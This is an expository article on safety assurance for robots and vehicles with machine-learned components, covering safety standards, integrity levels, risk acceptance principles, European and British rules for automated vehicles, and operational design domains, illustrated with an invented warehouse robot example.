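# Safety assurance for robots and autonomous machines with learned components

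## What a safety claim for an autonomous machine says, and why machine learning complicates it

Safety assurance means showing, before a machine operates near people, that it is acceptably safe within stated limits. Engineers have done this for decades with aircraft, railways, reactors and factory machinery, including some driverless systems such as London's Docklands Light Railway. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, note that these driverless systems have good safety records and work in controlled surroundings, where barriers keep people off the track and a signalling system controls the traffic. Driverless cars and mobile robots have much less of this protection. Many of them also depend on a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules, and this causes much of the new difficulty.

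A safety claim concerns a machine together with its use and its setting, because nobody can show that a robot is safe without qualification. A manufacturer can try to show that a particular robot, moving no faster than a stated speed in a certain kind of building, will injure people no more often than an agreed rate. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that may be physically the same in a factory and in a retirement home, yet presents different hazards in each. Engineers set out the argument and evidence for a safety claim in a document called a safety case.

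### Hazards, safety functions and integrity levels

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2004) explains hazard and risk using a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which workers lift to clean the blade. A hazard is a situation that can lead to harm, in this case a hand close to a blade that is still turning. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The injury might be a bruise or an amputation, and its probability depends partly on how often workers lift the cover, which might be many times a day or less than once a month.

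Designers use the hazard analysis to work out what the protection has to do, which is called the safety function. Here, the machine must cut power to the motor and apply a brake once the cover rises by 5 mm, so that the blade stops within one second. The designers then use the risk assessment to work out how reliably the function has to work, and express this as an integrity level. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic protective systems, has four levels, from SIL 1 (the lowest) to SIL 4, and IEC gives the blade's safety function SIL 2. Carmakers use a scale called ASIL, which runs from A to D, and machine builders often use performance levels, PL a to PL e. The level applies to the whole chain of equipment, here the cover switch, the circuit, the motor and the brake.

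Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control and protective systems working correctly. It includes a sensor that switches off an overheating motor but not heat-resistant insulation, although both protect against the same hazard.

Suppose a small program reads the cover switch and commands the brake. Engineers assure conventional software like this by tracing every line of code to a requirement and every safety requirement to a hazard. If the brake needs 0.8 seconds to stop the blade (an invented figure), 0.2 seconds remain for everything before braking, so the designers might require the program to cut the power within 0.1 seconds of the switch opening. The programmers turn that into a more detailed requirement on how often the program reads the switch, and then into a few lines of code. Reviewers and testers check each step, and if the blade ever turns under an open cover,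 an investigator can work back through the steps to find the one that failed.

### A warehouse robot

The chain is much harder to build when a camera replaces the cover switch. Suppose, with invented figures, that a wheeled robot carries goods through a warehouse at up to 1.5 m/s and meets people about ten times an hour. It would fall under ISO 3691-4, the part of ISO's *Industrial trucks — Safety requirements and verification* (2023) that covers driverless trucks and names autonomous mobile robots among its examples. A certified laser scanner near the floor measures distances in one horizontal plane, and the robot brakes when anything in that plane comes too close. The scanner can detect a worker's ankles but not the head and arms of someone leaning out from a rack, so the manufacturer adds cameras and a learned person detector, which uses the images to locate people.

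The manufacturer could have made the robot slower. ISO 12100, the general standard on machine hazards, would put such a measure first. It tells designers to limit a hazard by design where they can, then add protective devices, and rely on warnings only for what is left. But Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, point out that built-in limits on speed and force often reduce a machine's usefulness too much, and that a traditional protective device such as an emergency stop reacts in the same crude way to very different situations. Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, criticize conventional measures in factories on the same grounds and describe AI-based perception as a promising solution.

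Other certified sensors cover a volume, not just a plane. Drives & Controls' *First 3D ToF camera opens up a new dimension in safety* describes a camera from the German maker Sick certified to PL c, and New Equipment Digest's *Sonair's ADAR One Becomes First 3D Sensor Certified for Human-Robot Safety* describes an ultrasonic sensor certified to SIL 2 and PL d. Either would shrink the scanner's blind region. A person detector adds the ability to distinguish a worker from a pallet, so the robot can slow down for the worker and pass the pallet at full speed.

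### The 4+1 principles, and where learned components fall short

Software safety standards differ considerably in vocabulary and detail. In *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance* (2013), Hawkins, Habli and Kelly argued that they all share four underlying principles, plus one that cuts across the four (hence "4+1"). Burton and colleagues (2026) find that learned components leave a gap at each of the four principles.

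**Requirements must address the software's contribution to hazards.** A general requirement that software be correct can miss the particular failure that hurts someone. Hawkins and colleagues cite infusion pumps with "key bounce", in which the software read one keystroke as several, so that a nurse who entered 10 mL per hour could get 100. Once engineers have identified that failure, they can write a requirement against it. For a learned component, the specification stays incomplete. The robot's manufacturer can require the detector to report every person within four metres, but nobody can define a person in terms of pixels. That is why the developers used training, and as McDermid and colleagues put it, the objectives "are not directly defined". What the detector learns to report as a person therefore depends on what the training images happen to contain. Adler and Klaes add that engineers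 may not know everything the robot will meet. If they never thought of cyclists in an open yard, neither the requirements nor the tests will cover them.

**Engineers must preserve the intent of each requirement when they break it into smaller ones.** In September 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and ran off the end of the runway, and two of the 70 people aboard died. The high-level requirement that the spoilers and thrust reversers must not deploy in the air was sound. Under the detailed requirements, the software treated the aircraft as on the ground if both main landing gears carried weight or, for the spoilers only, if the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. The aircraft touched down banked to one side, so one gear carried no weight, and the wheel that did touch slid on the water without spinning up. The software therefore delayed the spoilers and reversers, as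 its specification required, even though the aircraft had landed.

The metrics used for learned components do not trace to risk. Developers translate "report every person in the robot's way" into a number they can compute, typically the share of labelled people that the detector finds in a set of images. This metric gives a worker thirty metres away the same weight as one kneeling two metres ahead. A retrained detector could therefore score higher by finding more of the distant people while missing more of the kneeling ones. The metric also counts each image separately, although a camera takes many images during one encounter. A single miss may do no harm, but an odd posture or bad light tends to last through the whole encounter and can cause the detector to miss the person repeatedly.

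**The software must satisfy its requirements.** Hawkins and colleagues judge that the standards cover this best, though practice has fallen short even here. NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999, probably because the software shut down the descent engines too early, and reviewers found that the tests had not adequately covered brief false signals from the touchdown sensors. With conventional software, engineers can combine tests with code review and sometimes mathematical proof. Reviewers can learn very little from reading a neural network's trained weights, so the safety case relies on statistical testing, which is impractical for rare failures. If a robot's detector handles about 3,000 independent encounters without a miss, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that it misses at most one in 1,000. To claim at most one in 100,000, they need about 300,000 encounters. At ten an hour, that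 takes 30,000 hours, or more than three years of continuous testing. The calculation holds only if the detector does not change during the test and the encounters resemble those of real use.

**Engineers must identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour that the requirements did not foresee.** In August 2005, a Boeing 777 out of Perth gave its crew false alerts and dangerous autopilot commands. One of its accelerometers had failed four years earlier, and the software had correctly ignored it and used a back-up. But a restart erased the record of the failure, so when the back-up also failed, the software went back to the broken sensor. The principle also covers coding errors, such as the imprecise number conversion that contributed to a Patriot battery's failure to intercept a missile that killed 28 soldiers during the first Gulf War. Hawkins and colleagues find the standards weakest on this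 principle, since none explicitly requires hazard analysis of the software as its design develops.

In both of those cases, an engineer who finds the error can correct it. The developers of a learned component know that it will still have errors when they finish. They can collect the images in which the detector missed someone and retrain it, but this may fix those misses and introduce others. So the designers have to assume that the detector will sometimes be wrong, and build the rest of the robot to allow for that.

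**Confidence must match the software's contribution to risk.** This is the "+1" principle. The flight computer of the Boeing 777 is the only source of control over pitch, roll and yaw, so its makers needed the highest level of assurance, with triple redundancy and mathematical proofs. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain has a computerised protection system and a separate hard-wired one. The two fail independently enough that the engineers could divide the risk between them and require less confidence in the software. The same reasoning applies to the warehouse robot when a person crosses the scanner's plane and is also in view of the camera, but not when the worker leans out from the rack, because the detector is then the only protection.

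The standards put this principle into practice through integrity levels, and Adler and Klaes doubt that the method will carry over to machine learning. The standards list measures for developers to apply at each level, but these measures are meant for hand-written software. Drawing up equivalent lists for machine learning would require knowing how effective the existing measures are, and the standards give no figures for that. Their probability targets apply to random hardware failures, while they treat every software fault as systematic. Common classification models also fall far short of the targets. A SIL 4 function may fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands, whereas Adler and Klaes in 2022 put the models' error rate between one in ten and one in 1,000. Few machines near people need SIL 4, but if the robot's detector missed one encounter in 1,000, it would still miss somebody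 about every hundred hours.

### When nothing has broken

Functional safety grew up around the everyday idea that an accident means something went wrong with the machine. A fault is a broken part, or a mistake in the design or code, that makes the system deviate from what its designers intended. The Warsaw landing does not fit this idea well, because the software met its specification. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) has a separate standard for such cases in road vehicles, ISO 21448, which calls their cause a functional insufficiency. This is a shortfall in what a system can do, or in what its designers specified, that leads to hazardous behaviour although nothing has broken. A driving system that cannot handle an unusual road sign because nobody put the sign in the specification has an insufficiency of specification. A sensor with too short a range has a performance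 insufficiency.

The shortfall can have no effect for years until a triggering condition exposes it. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead and brakes hard on a motorway. The triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle at that moment. For the warehouse robot, it might be low sun through a loading door or a worker on hands and knees.

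ISO acknowledges that one could count functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, which is reasonable because an incomplete specification is somebody's mistake. The reason for a separate standard is practical. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, assumes that the intended function is safe, so its remedies address departures from that function. With redundancy, for example, a second computer can take over if the robot's computer fails. But if the detector misses a kneeling worker, a second computer running the same detector on the same images will miss the worker too.

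In learned components, insufficiencies matter more than faults. A detector that overlooks someone is usually running on working hardware and computing exactly what its training produced. Faults such as a cracked lens or a loose cable also occur, and engineers have long experience in catching them with self-tests and spare parts, but that experience doesn't make the detector better at recognising people. Consistent with this, ISO's list of causes includes poor perception of the surroundings, sensitivity to small changes in sensor input and unexpected decisions, which ISO says matter particularly for machine learning. This argument is based on how the parts work, not on accident counts.

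Most of the older safety standards deal with faults, while the newer ones for road vehicles also cover hazards that arise without a fault.

| Machine | Standard | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Any machine with electronic protective systems | IEC 61508 | Functional safety, graded from SIL 1 to SIL 4 |
| Machinery in general | ISO 12100 | Types of hazard, and the order of measures against them |
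| Industrial robots | ISO 10218 | Safety of robots and of the cells in which they work |
| Driverless trucks and mobile robots | ISO 3691-4 | Safety requirements and how to verify them |
| Road vehicles: faults | ISO 26262 | Functional safety of electrical and electronic systems |
| Road vehicles: functional insufficiencies | ISO 21448 | Safety of the intended function when nothing has broken |
| Road vehicles: learned components | ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI in the vehicle |
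| Aircraft | DO-178C | Assurance of airborne software |

Some of these standards are about to change. Voting closed on 13 November 2026 on a third edition of the first part of IEC 61508, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). Its scope now mentions artificial intelligence as a class of software, but the related new requirements go no further than the hazard and risk analysis, and IEC refers readers to outside guidance for the rest. ISO 21448, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is marked for revision in its catalogue entry. Outside the standards bodies, engineers at York have published AMLAS, a step-by-step method for building the safety argument for a learned component.

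### What a validity claim contains

Developers usually describe learned components with a benchmark score. They might report that a detector found 97% of the people in a public set of images. How useful that score is to a warehouse owner depends on how closely the images resemble the warehouse, which the score does not measure.

A validity claim has four parts: a performance level, the conditions under which the component reaches it, the confidence that the evidence supports, and the period for which the claim holds. For the warehouse robot, the manufacturer could claim (the figures are again invented) that the detector misses no more than one in 1,000 encounters with people who stand, bend or kneel within four metres, in dry indoor aisles with at least 200 lux of light. The manufacturer would have 95% confidence in this, and the claim would lapse after twelve months, or sooner if anyone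 changed the camera, the software or the lighting.

The performance level is measured per encounter because an encounter can end in an injury. The manufacturer claims nothing outside the stated conditions, which overlap with the operational design domain, engineers' term for the external circumstances a system is designed for. The 95% confidence describes the test, though readers often confuse it with the detector's performance. If the true miss rate were above one in 1,000, a test result this good would occur by chance at most one time in twenty. ISO similarly defines validation as assurance, with "a sufficient level of confidence", that a system will meet its acceptance criteria.

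Benchmark scores include nothing equivalent to a safety claim's period of validity. A score measured on images from 2023 remains true of those images, but the warehouse gets new racks, lamps and winter clothing for its staff, and the detector then meets data unlike those in its tests. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 added a clause on the operation phase, the period after the maker releases the function to users.

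Anyone who keeps records can also prove a validity claim wrong. A robot that works 2,000 hours a year at ten encounters an hour has 20,000 encounters. The claim above allows about 20 misses in that time, so 60 would refute it. Whether even 20 misses are tolerable is a separate question that depends on how many the scanner would catch, how many people would step aside in time, and how badly a collision at 1.5 m/s would injure the rest.

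## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

An acceptance criterion is the highest level of remaining risk at which a manufacturer may release a machine. Somebody has to choose that level, and no measurement can settle the choice, because it depends on what risk people will tolerate and for what benefit. Haugen and Rausand's *Risk Assessment* cites a Norwegian standard that requires an organisation to set its criteria before it analyses the risk. Otherwise, an analyst who already knows the result could choose a criterion to fit it.

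### Five principles

**As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP)** comes from Britain's Health and Safety Executive and divides risk into three zones. The operator must reduce any risk above an upper limit and need do nothing more about risk below a lower one. In between, the operator has to keep looking for further measures and adopt those whose cost is reasonable. Haugen and Rausand give an example with an upper limit of one death per 1,000 people a year and a lower limit of one per 100,000. They also report that the Norwegian transport sector values a prevented death at about 25 million kroner. At that value, a measure that would prevent one death in 1,000 years at a site is worth up to 25,000 kroner a year, or ten times that if the risk is close to the upper limit. ALARP keeps pushing risk down after a machine has met the minimum, but the result depends on whose costs are counted. Companies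 that consider only their own costs and savings often find that few or no measures are financially worthwhile.

**GAMAB**, from the French for "globally at least as good", applies in France to guided transport such as railways. It requires a new system's overall risk to be no higher than that of an equivalent existing system. This avoids the need to put a price on a life or agree on an absolute limit, because the public already lives with the older system. But the principle requires an existing system for comparison, and because it limits only overall risk, some risks can rise if others fall enough to offset them.

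**Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM)**, which German engineers apply to transport, starts from the risk of dying from technology, broadly defined to include work, machines, traffic and sport. In developed countries this risk is lowest for children aged 5 to 15, at about two deaths per 10,000 a year. A new system may add at most 5% of that, or one death per 100,000 a year. The argument for MEM is based on equality, because it protects each individual from a large extra risk even when everyone else would benefit.

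**Positive risk balance**, the principle that carmakers cite most, holds that an automated vehicle should cause fewer deaths and injuries than human drivers do. According to *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023), the drafters of ISO 5083, a standard for automated driving systems, set out to build on the 2017 recommendations of a German ethics commission, where the principle originated. The principle is easy to explain, and it makes clear that if automated vehicles are safer, delaying them leads to more deaths.

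**Comparison with a careful and competent driver** sets a higher standard than comparison with the average driver, because the average includes drunk, tired and distracted people. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for a level at least equal to that of careful and competent drivers. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains that this is already the legal benchmark for humans. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation published in June, proposes to set the standard at exactly that level. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents favoured this standard and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a more ambitious one. The government replies that nobody has defined a higher standard that can be measured, and that developing one would delay the vehicles and their benefits.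 Its own standard is also imprecise. Participants in its research workshops found "careful and competent" ambiguous, and tended to describe it through behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, rather than through accident rates.

### From a hazard to an integrity level

For each safety function, machinery designers use a risk graph, a short decision tree that leads from a description of the hazard to the reliability the function needs. They rarely start from deaths per year. The graph in ISO 13849, the standard that defines performance levels (PLs), has three yes-or-no questions: whether the injury could be serious (irreversible or fatal), whether people are exposed often or for long, and whether there is little chance of avoiding the harm once the danger arises. A slight injury starts at PL a and a serious one at PL c. Frequent or long exposure raises the level by one step, and so does a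 low chance of avoiding the harm.

A loaded warehouse robot could crush a worker against a rack, which counts as a serious injury, and ten encounters an hour count as frequent exposure. The required performance level (PL) is d if the worker can see the robot coming at walking pace and usually step aside, but e if the worker is leaning out of a rack with their back turned and cannot avoid it. PL e allows only a tenth of the failure rate that PL d does, so the allowed failure rate depends heavily on how the designer expects a startled person to react.

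| One dangerous failure in | ISO 13849 | IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 100,000 hours | PL a | no level |
| 100,000 to about 333,000 hours | PL b | SIL 1 |
| about 333,000 to 1 million hours | PL c | SIL 1 |
| 1 million to 10 million hours | PL d | SIL 2 |
| 10 million to 100 million hours | PL e | SIL 3 |
| 100 million to 1 billion hours | no level | SIL 4 |

The IEC 61508 column applies to functions that work continuously or that the machine calls on more than once a year.

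Carmakers derive the ASIL in much the same way, from severity, exposure and controllability. Controllability depends largely on what the driver can do to avoid the harm, and Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, note that this makes it a problematic input once there is no driver. They also find that ISO 26262 does not explicitly require adding up the risks of separate hazards. A vehicle with twenty hazards, each just within the same risk limit, could therefore carry nearly twenty times that limit in total. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, strongly recommends adding the risks up.

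The hourly bands apply to failures of safety functions and do not cover functional insufficiencies. A PL d rating on the robot's scanner means that a dangerous failure of the protective function, such as a broken part that stops it from braking, should occur less than once in a million hours. The rating does not cover how often a working camera and detector will overlook a kneeling worker. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, makes the same distinction in its guidance on driverless vehicles and expects manufacturers to estimate the two kinds of risk by different methods. For functional insufficiencies, a manufacturer has to set a target for the harm itself.

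### The European figure for driverless vehicles

European law contains one such target. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, a risk is unreasonable if it exceeds that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The manufacturer must define acceptance criteria from accident data, the performance of carefully driven vehicles and the state of the art, where such data exist. A footnote gives an indicative value of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. The footnote remains in force, unchanged by the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which amended the rules in March and added requirements for automated parking.

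At an average of 50 km/h, a vehicle covers 500 million kilometres in ten million hours, so the criterion allows two deaths per billion kilometres. NHTSA, the American road safety agency, estimated 1.20 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles for 2024, which is about 7.5 per billion kilometres. Official figures for Great Britain in the same year, which include drunk drivers and motorcyclists, work out at about 3. A vehicle that just met the criterion would have just over a quarter of the death rate of average American traffic, but about two-thirds of the British rate.

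The result also depends heavily on speed. A shuttle that averages 25 km/h could meet the hourly figure while causing four deaths per billion kilometres, a rate worse than the British average. At 100 km/h on a motorway, the limit would be one death over the same distance. The principles also lead to different conclusions about the hourly figure. Someone who rides alone for an hour a day could face a yearly risk of death of up to 3.65 in 100,000, if the passenger were always the one who died. That is more than three times the risk MEM allows a new system to add.

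The figure has modest legal weight. The Commission says that it "could be considered", and manufacturers may use another metric, such as injuries or collisions, if they show that safety does not suffer. The JRC adds that the figure comes from aggregated accident data and does not account for careful drivers or the state of the art, both of which manufacturers are to consider under the regulation. Without adjustment, the figure is therefore little more than a starting point.

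### Who bears the risk, and compared with whom

Average safety can improve while some people become less safe. Koopman and Widen imagine a technology that halves all road deaths but doubles those of pedestrians. In a hypothetical city, total deaths would fall from 100 to 50 a year while pedestrian deaths rose from 20 to 40. The technology would meet both the positive risk balance and GAMAB criteria. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) describes one way this could happen. Planning software that minimises risk as calculated from the vehicle's own position may increase risk for others on the road.

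There is some evidence that the burdens of robotaxis fall unevenly, but it is thin. The San Francisco Fire Department reported 74 incidents involving robotaxis, 11 of them in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district. Koopman and Widen call this concerning. But the district is among the busiest in the country for emergency calls, and without the number of robotaxi miles driven there, we cannot tell whether the rate per mile was higher than elsewhere.

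They propose treating safety as a set of constraints that the machine must all meet, rather than as one quantity to minimise. Positive risk balance can be one constraint, alongside limits on the risk to particular groups and on breaking traffic law. Regulators already impose some constraints of this kind. The European regulation forbids a vehicle to weigh lives by personal characteristics or to prioritise its occupants over people outside it, and the British draft tells manufacturers to avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), by researchers at York, goes further by including equity, privacy and other ethical questions in the safety case alongside the technical evidence, so that whoever makes a trade-off has to write it down and defend it.

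This answers the objection, but Koopman and Widen admit that some constraints might reduce the net benefit, and possibly even net safety. In the invented city, a rule that no group may become less safe would keep the technology off the road, and 50 more people would die each year than with it. Somebody who cares only about the total will reject the rule, while somebody who thinks that pedestrians never agreed to take on more risk so that passengers could be safer will insist on it. An ethical argument in a safety case can make this disagreement explicit but cannot resolve it. In practice, a developer can often avoid the choice by fixing whatever endangers the pedestrians, and a constraint gives it a reason to do so before release.

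The human baseline is also hard to establish. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns against using a national fatality rate as the target, because the vehicle may drive only on certain roads and in certain weather. The fair comparison is with human drivers in the same operational design domain, but data on them are scarce. The JRC points out that databases record injury severity in different ways and contain few of the worst crashes, and the British government cannot vouch for the collision records of some police forces. For automated vehicles, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at the robotaxi company Waymo observe that the crash reports American regulators publish omit the miles driven, which are needed to calculate a crash rate.

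Old data can also make the target too lenient. While the EU rules were in draft, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected that a maker of parking systems could rely on decades-old national figures for quite different vehicles. It asked for recent, local data and a target stricter than current performance. The final text requires neither, but it limits the comparison to similar services and situations.

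Manufacturers have a lot of room to choose a flattering number. Haugen and Rausand list robustness against manipulation among the requirements for any risk metric, and a rate per hour is easy to manipulate. If a robotaxi company adds thousands of quiet hours at night, the rate falls even though the vehicles are no safer near a school. Koopman and Widen describe a car that rolls through stop signs whenever the junction looks clear. A study might find that this prevents rear-end collisions, and the developer could then present a traffic offence as a safety measure. One American recall concerned driving software that rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. A good figure can also become outdated. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* points out that a software update can introduce a major safety problem after the statistics looked favourable.

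The British government has decided not to set a numerical safety target. Its draft instead has ten principles about behaviour, such as responding to hazards and adapting to the weather, which examiners can test before release. The government argues that the first British fleets will be too small to yield statistically significant results, and that collision figures arrive too late for a decision on authorisation. Both points are sound, but the draft cannot show that good behaviour in tests will lead to fewer deaths on the road. The government expects that it will, and the Act requires the government to check the fleet's performance every year. Manufacturers would find it harder to show that they meet a numerical target, but a failure to meet one would be harder to explain away once accident records are available. Each approach makes up for weaknesses in the other, and a manufacturer can use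 both.

### A target for the warehouse robot

The robot's manufacturer does so, with an illustrative target of no more than one undetected dangerous approach per million hours of operation. An approach counts as dangerous if the robot moves towards a person at a speed that could injure them and is too close to stop in time. It counts as undetected if neither the scanner nor the person detector has made the robot brake. The target covers all causes, including broken parts and failures to detect a person.

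To see whether this is strict enough, suppose a warehouse has 100 workers and 50 robots, each robot working 2,000 hours a year. The fleet runs 100,000 hours a year, so the target allows one such approach every ten years. If one in a hundred of these approaches killed somebody, the site would average one death every 1,000 years, and each worker's yearly risk would be one in 100,000. That is the most risk MEM allows a new system to add, and it matches the lower ALARP limit in Haugen and Rausand's example.

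The manufacturer adds two conditions because of the objections above. The rate counts only hours when the robot is moving and people are in the building, so nobody can improve it by leaving robots on their chargers. The miss rate for people who are bending or kneeling must also be no more than twice the rate for people who are standing. Otherwise the robot could meet its target while nearly all the danger fell on workers who pick from the lowest shelves.

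At the claimed miss rate, the detector alone misses somebody about once every hundred hours, 10,000 times the target rate. Most of those misses do no harm, however. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes how to estimate a driving system's risk by multiplying how often each scenario occurs by the probability of a crash and by its consequences, then adding up the results. For the robot, suppose that the scanner's plane misses the person in one encounter in 100, and that the robot is heading straight for the person in one in ten of those encounters. With ten encounters an hour and one detector miss in 1,000, the hourly rate is 10 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.001, or one undetected dangerous approach in 100,000 hours.

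This rate is still ten times too high, and it may be optimistic because it uses the detector's average miss rate. People who lean out of racks are in unusual postures and often half hidden, so the detector may miss them more often. If it misses one in 100 of them, the rate rises to one in 10,000 hours. Hardware failures also count against the allowance, and a scanner function at the weak end of PL d could use all of it by failing dangerously about once in a million hours. The manufacturer can bring the rate within the allowance with a better detector, a lower speed beside the racks, or a rule that keeps robots out of an aisle while someone is picking there.

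## Defining the conditions in which the machine may operate

The warehouse robot's target of one undetected dangerous approach per million hours means little until the manufacturer specifies the operating conditions it covers. A detector that performs well under bright lamps may do much worse at dusk with the loading doors open. Engineers therefore specify an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions a system is designed for. Developers later choose training data and tests to match the ODD, and the machine needs a way to stop safely when conditions fall outside it.

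### How developers write an ODD

The driverless vehicle field has the most developed vocabulary for describing operating conditions. A British specification, BSI's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), informed the international standard ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023). BSI withdrew the specification in March 2025 and replaced it with *PAS 1883:2025* (2025), a guide to applying the ISO standard.

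Both the 2020 text and ISO 34503 sort conditions into three groups. Scenery is whatever stays in place, such as roads, junctions and buildings. Environmental conditions include weather, light, dust and radio connections. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself, including its speed. (The next section deals with the robot's own speed, distance and force limits.)

Within each group, the developer states what is permitted, in numbers where possible. BSI suggests bands for many attributes, such as 2.5 to 7.6 mm an hour for moderate rain and 7.6 to 50 mm for heavy rain. The organisers of an off-road trial at London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park permitted up to 10 mm an hour. That limit falls within the heavy band, so permitting "heavy rain" without a number would have allowed up to 50 mm an hour. BSI also requires developers to state the period and area over which they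 average the rainfall, because a short burst at the vehicle's position can far exceed the average.

The lighting bands for roads do not always suit other places. BSI counts more than 2,000 lux as day, less than 1 lux as night, and everything in between as low ambient light. A well-lit warehouse at 500 lux and a cellar at 5 lux fall into the same band, so a robot's manufacturer has to define narrower ones.

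Some conditions are acceptable separately but not together. BSI gives the examples of a vehicle that may use motorways only when it is not raining, and one that may drive at 70 mph in the dry but 40 mph in the rain. A checklist with one row per attribute cannot easily record such rules, so developers add them as written exceptions.

An ODD also needs a rule for anything it does not list. *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (Connected Places Catapult, 2020) distinguishes restrictive definitions from permissive ones. A restrictive definition lists what is allowed and excludes everything else. A permissive definition lists what is forbidden, which leaves it unclear whether the vehicle may operate around something the vocabulary has no word for. If a warehouse buys its first stock-counting drone, a restrictive ODD bars the warehouse's robots from operating near it until somebody has assessed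 the combination.

Restrictive definitions can also cause gaps in testing when the vocabulary changes. If a standards committee adds a new type of junction to the vocabulary, an existing restrictive ODD will exclude it, even though the vehicle may have been driving through such junctions for years. A search for test scenarios that match the ODD will then leave those junctions out. Connected Places Catapult therefore recommends tying every ODD to one version of the vocabulary.

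It also proposes that an ODD should contain only conditions that are predictable before the vehicle commits to entering them. A developer may restrict a vehicle to urban roads in daylight, since maps and calendars show where and when those occur. But an ODD that permits motorways cannot sensibly exclude being overtaken, because another driver can overtake at any moment. WMG's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), in a proposal to correct draft United Nations guidance on safety cases, points out that an ODD also does not define how the surrounding traffic behaves. Developers describe that behaviour in test scenarios instead.

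ISO distinguishes the operational design domain (ODD), which is a specification of the system, from the target operational domain, which describes the real conditions where the system will work. Those conditions may well include some outside the ODD, in which case the developer needs additional measures, such as a safe fallback.

### Factory machines and aircraft

ISO 12100 sets out a similar step for machine builders. Before they look for hazards, they determine the limits of the machinery: who will use it and how, how much space it and the people around it need, how long its parts last, and what temperatures, dust or weather it must withstand. Unlike an ODD, these limits include reasonably foreseeable misuse. For example, a manufacturer may exclude low sun from a robot's ODD, but under ISO 12100 it must still assess what happens if someone props open the loading door and lets the sun in.

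The limits of the machinery are too coarse for a learned component. "Indoor use, 5 to 40 °C" is enough to select a motor or a cable, but a developer cannot tell from it which images to collect.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks for two descriptions of operating conditions. The operational domain covers the whole system and is a more formal version of the operating conditions that aircraft makers have always recorded. The operational design domain (ODD) covers only the learned component and refines the operational domain to the detail that developers need for choosing data, training the model and monitoring its inputs. In road vehicles, by contrast, the ODD normally covers the complete driving system. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes the aviation approach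 as starting from data, whereas carmakers start from scenarios. The researchers classify the data that a component can encounter in operation and use the categories to set requirements.

EASA does not prescribe how to get from the system's operational domain to the learned component's operational design domain (ODD). *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers first describe how the aircraft system will be used, then define its operational domain and divide its functions among components, and then derive the learned component's ODD. EASA (2026) has since published a draft third issue of its guidance that covers reinforcement learning and operations with no human present, with comments due by 12 August.

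### The scene and the image

People describe operating conditions in terms of the scene, such as rain, night or a person crouching. The semantic input space is the range of scenes described this way. A robot's person detector, though, receives a grid of numbers from a camera. The syntactic input space is the range of those grids, described by properties such as resolution, brightness and noise.

The light level around a robot is only loosely connected to the average brightness of its camera images. Suppose, with invented figures, that the camera needs an exposure of 5 milliseconds at 800 lux. At 200 lux it needs 20 milliseconds for an equally bright image. A worker crossing in front of the robot at 1.5 m/s moves 3 cm during the longer exposure. If the worker is two metres away and the lens has a focal length of 600 pixels, the image of the worker is blurred across nine pixels, compared with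 about two at the shorter exposure. The average brightness is the same in both cases, so a brightness check would not detect the problem. The camera could instead keep the short exposure and amplify the signal fourfold, but this would also amplify the noise.

A minimum of 200 lux only partly determines the image the detector receives, which also depends on the lens, the camera settings and the dirt on the glass. Limits on image quality would not be enough on their own either, because a sharp, bright, low-noise image can show somebody in a posture that never occurred in training. A site manager could also do little with a limit on pixel noise, but can replace a lamp or dry a floor.

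The manufacturer therefore writes both kinds of limit and checks that they agree. If the developers trained the detector on images with exposures of up to 10 milliseconds, the camera above needs at least 400 lux. To keep the limit at 200 lux, the manufacturer has to fit a lens that admits twice as much light or retrain the detector on blurrier images.

Weather limits can be described by physical measures, such as droplet size, or by visibility. Connected Places Catapult notes that physical measures relate more directly to how weather affects a sensor, but forecasts and historical records rarely include them. Visibility is easier to understand and look up, but BSI warns that it is based on human sight and applies directly only to sensors that work at visible wavelengths, so a visibility limit written for a camera may be wrong for a laser scanner.

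### Deriving the conditions from data

Experts can usually list the attributes that matter and give a range for each, but they find it much harder to specify how the attributes depend on one another, for instance how an aircraft's landing speed varies with weather and visibility. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster et al., 2026) presents a method for deriving the operating conditions from past operating records. The method treats each record as a point whose coordinates are the measured conditions, and draws a region around the points.

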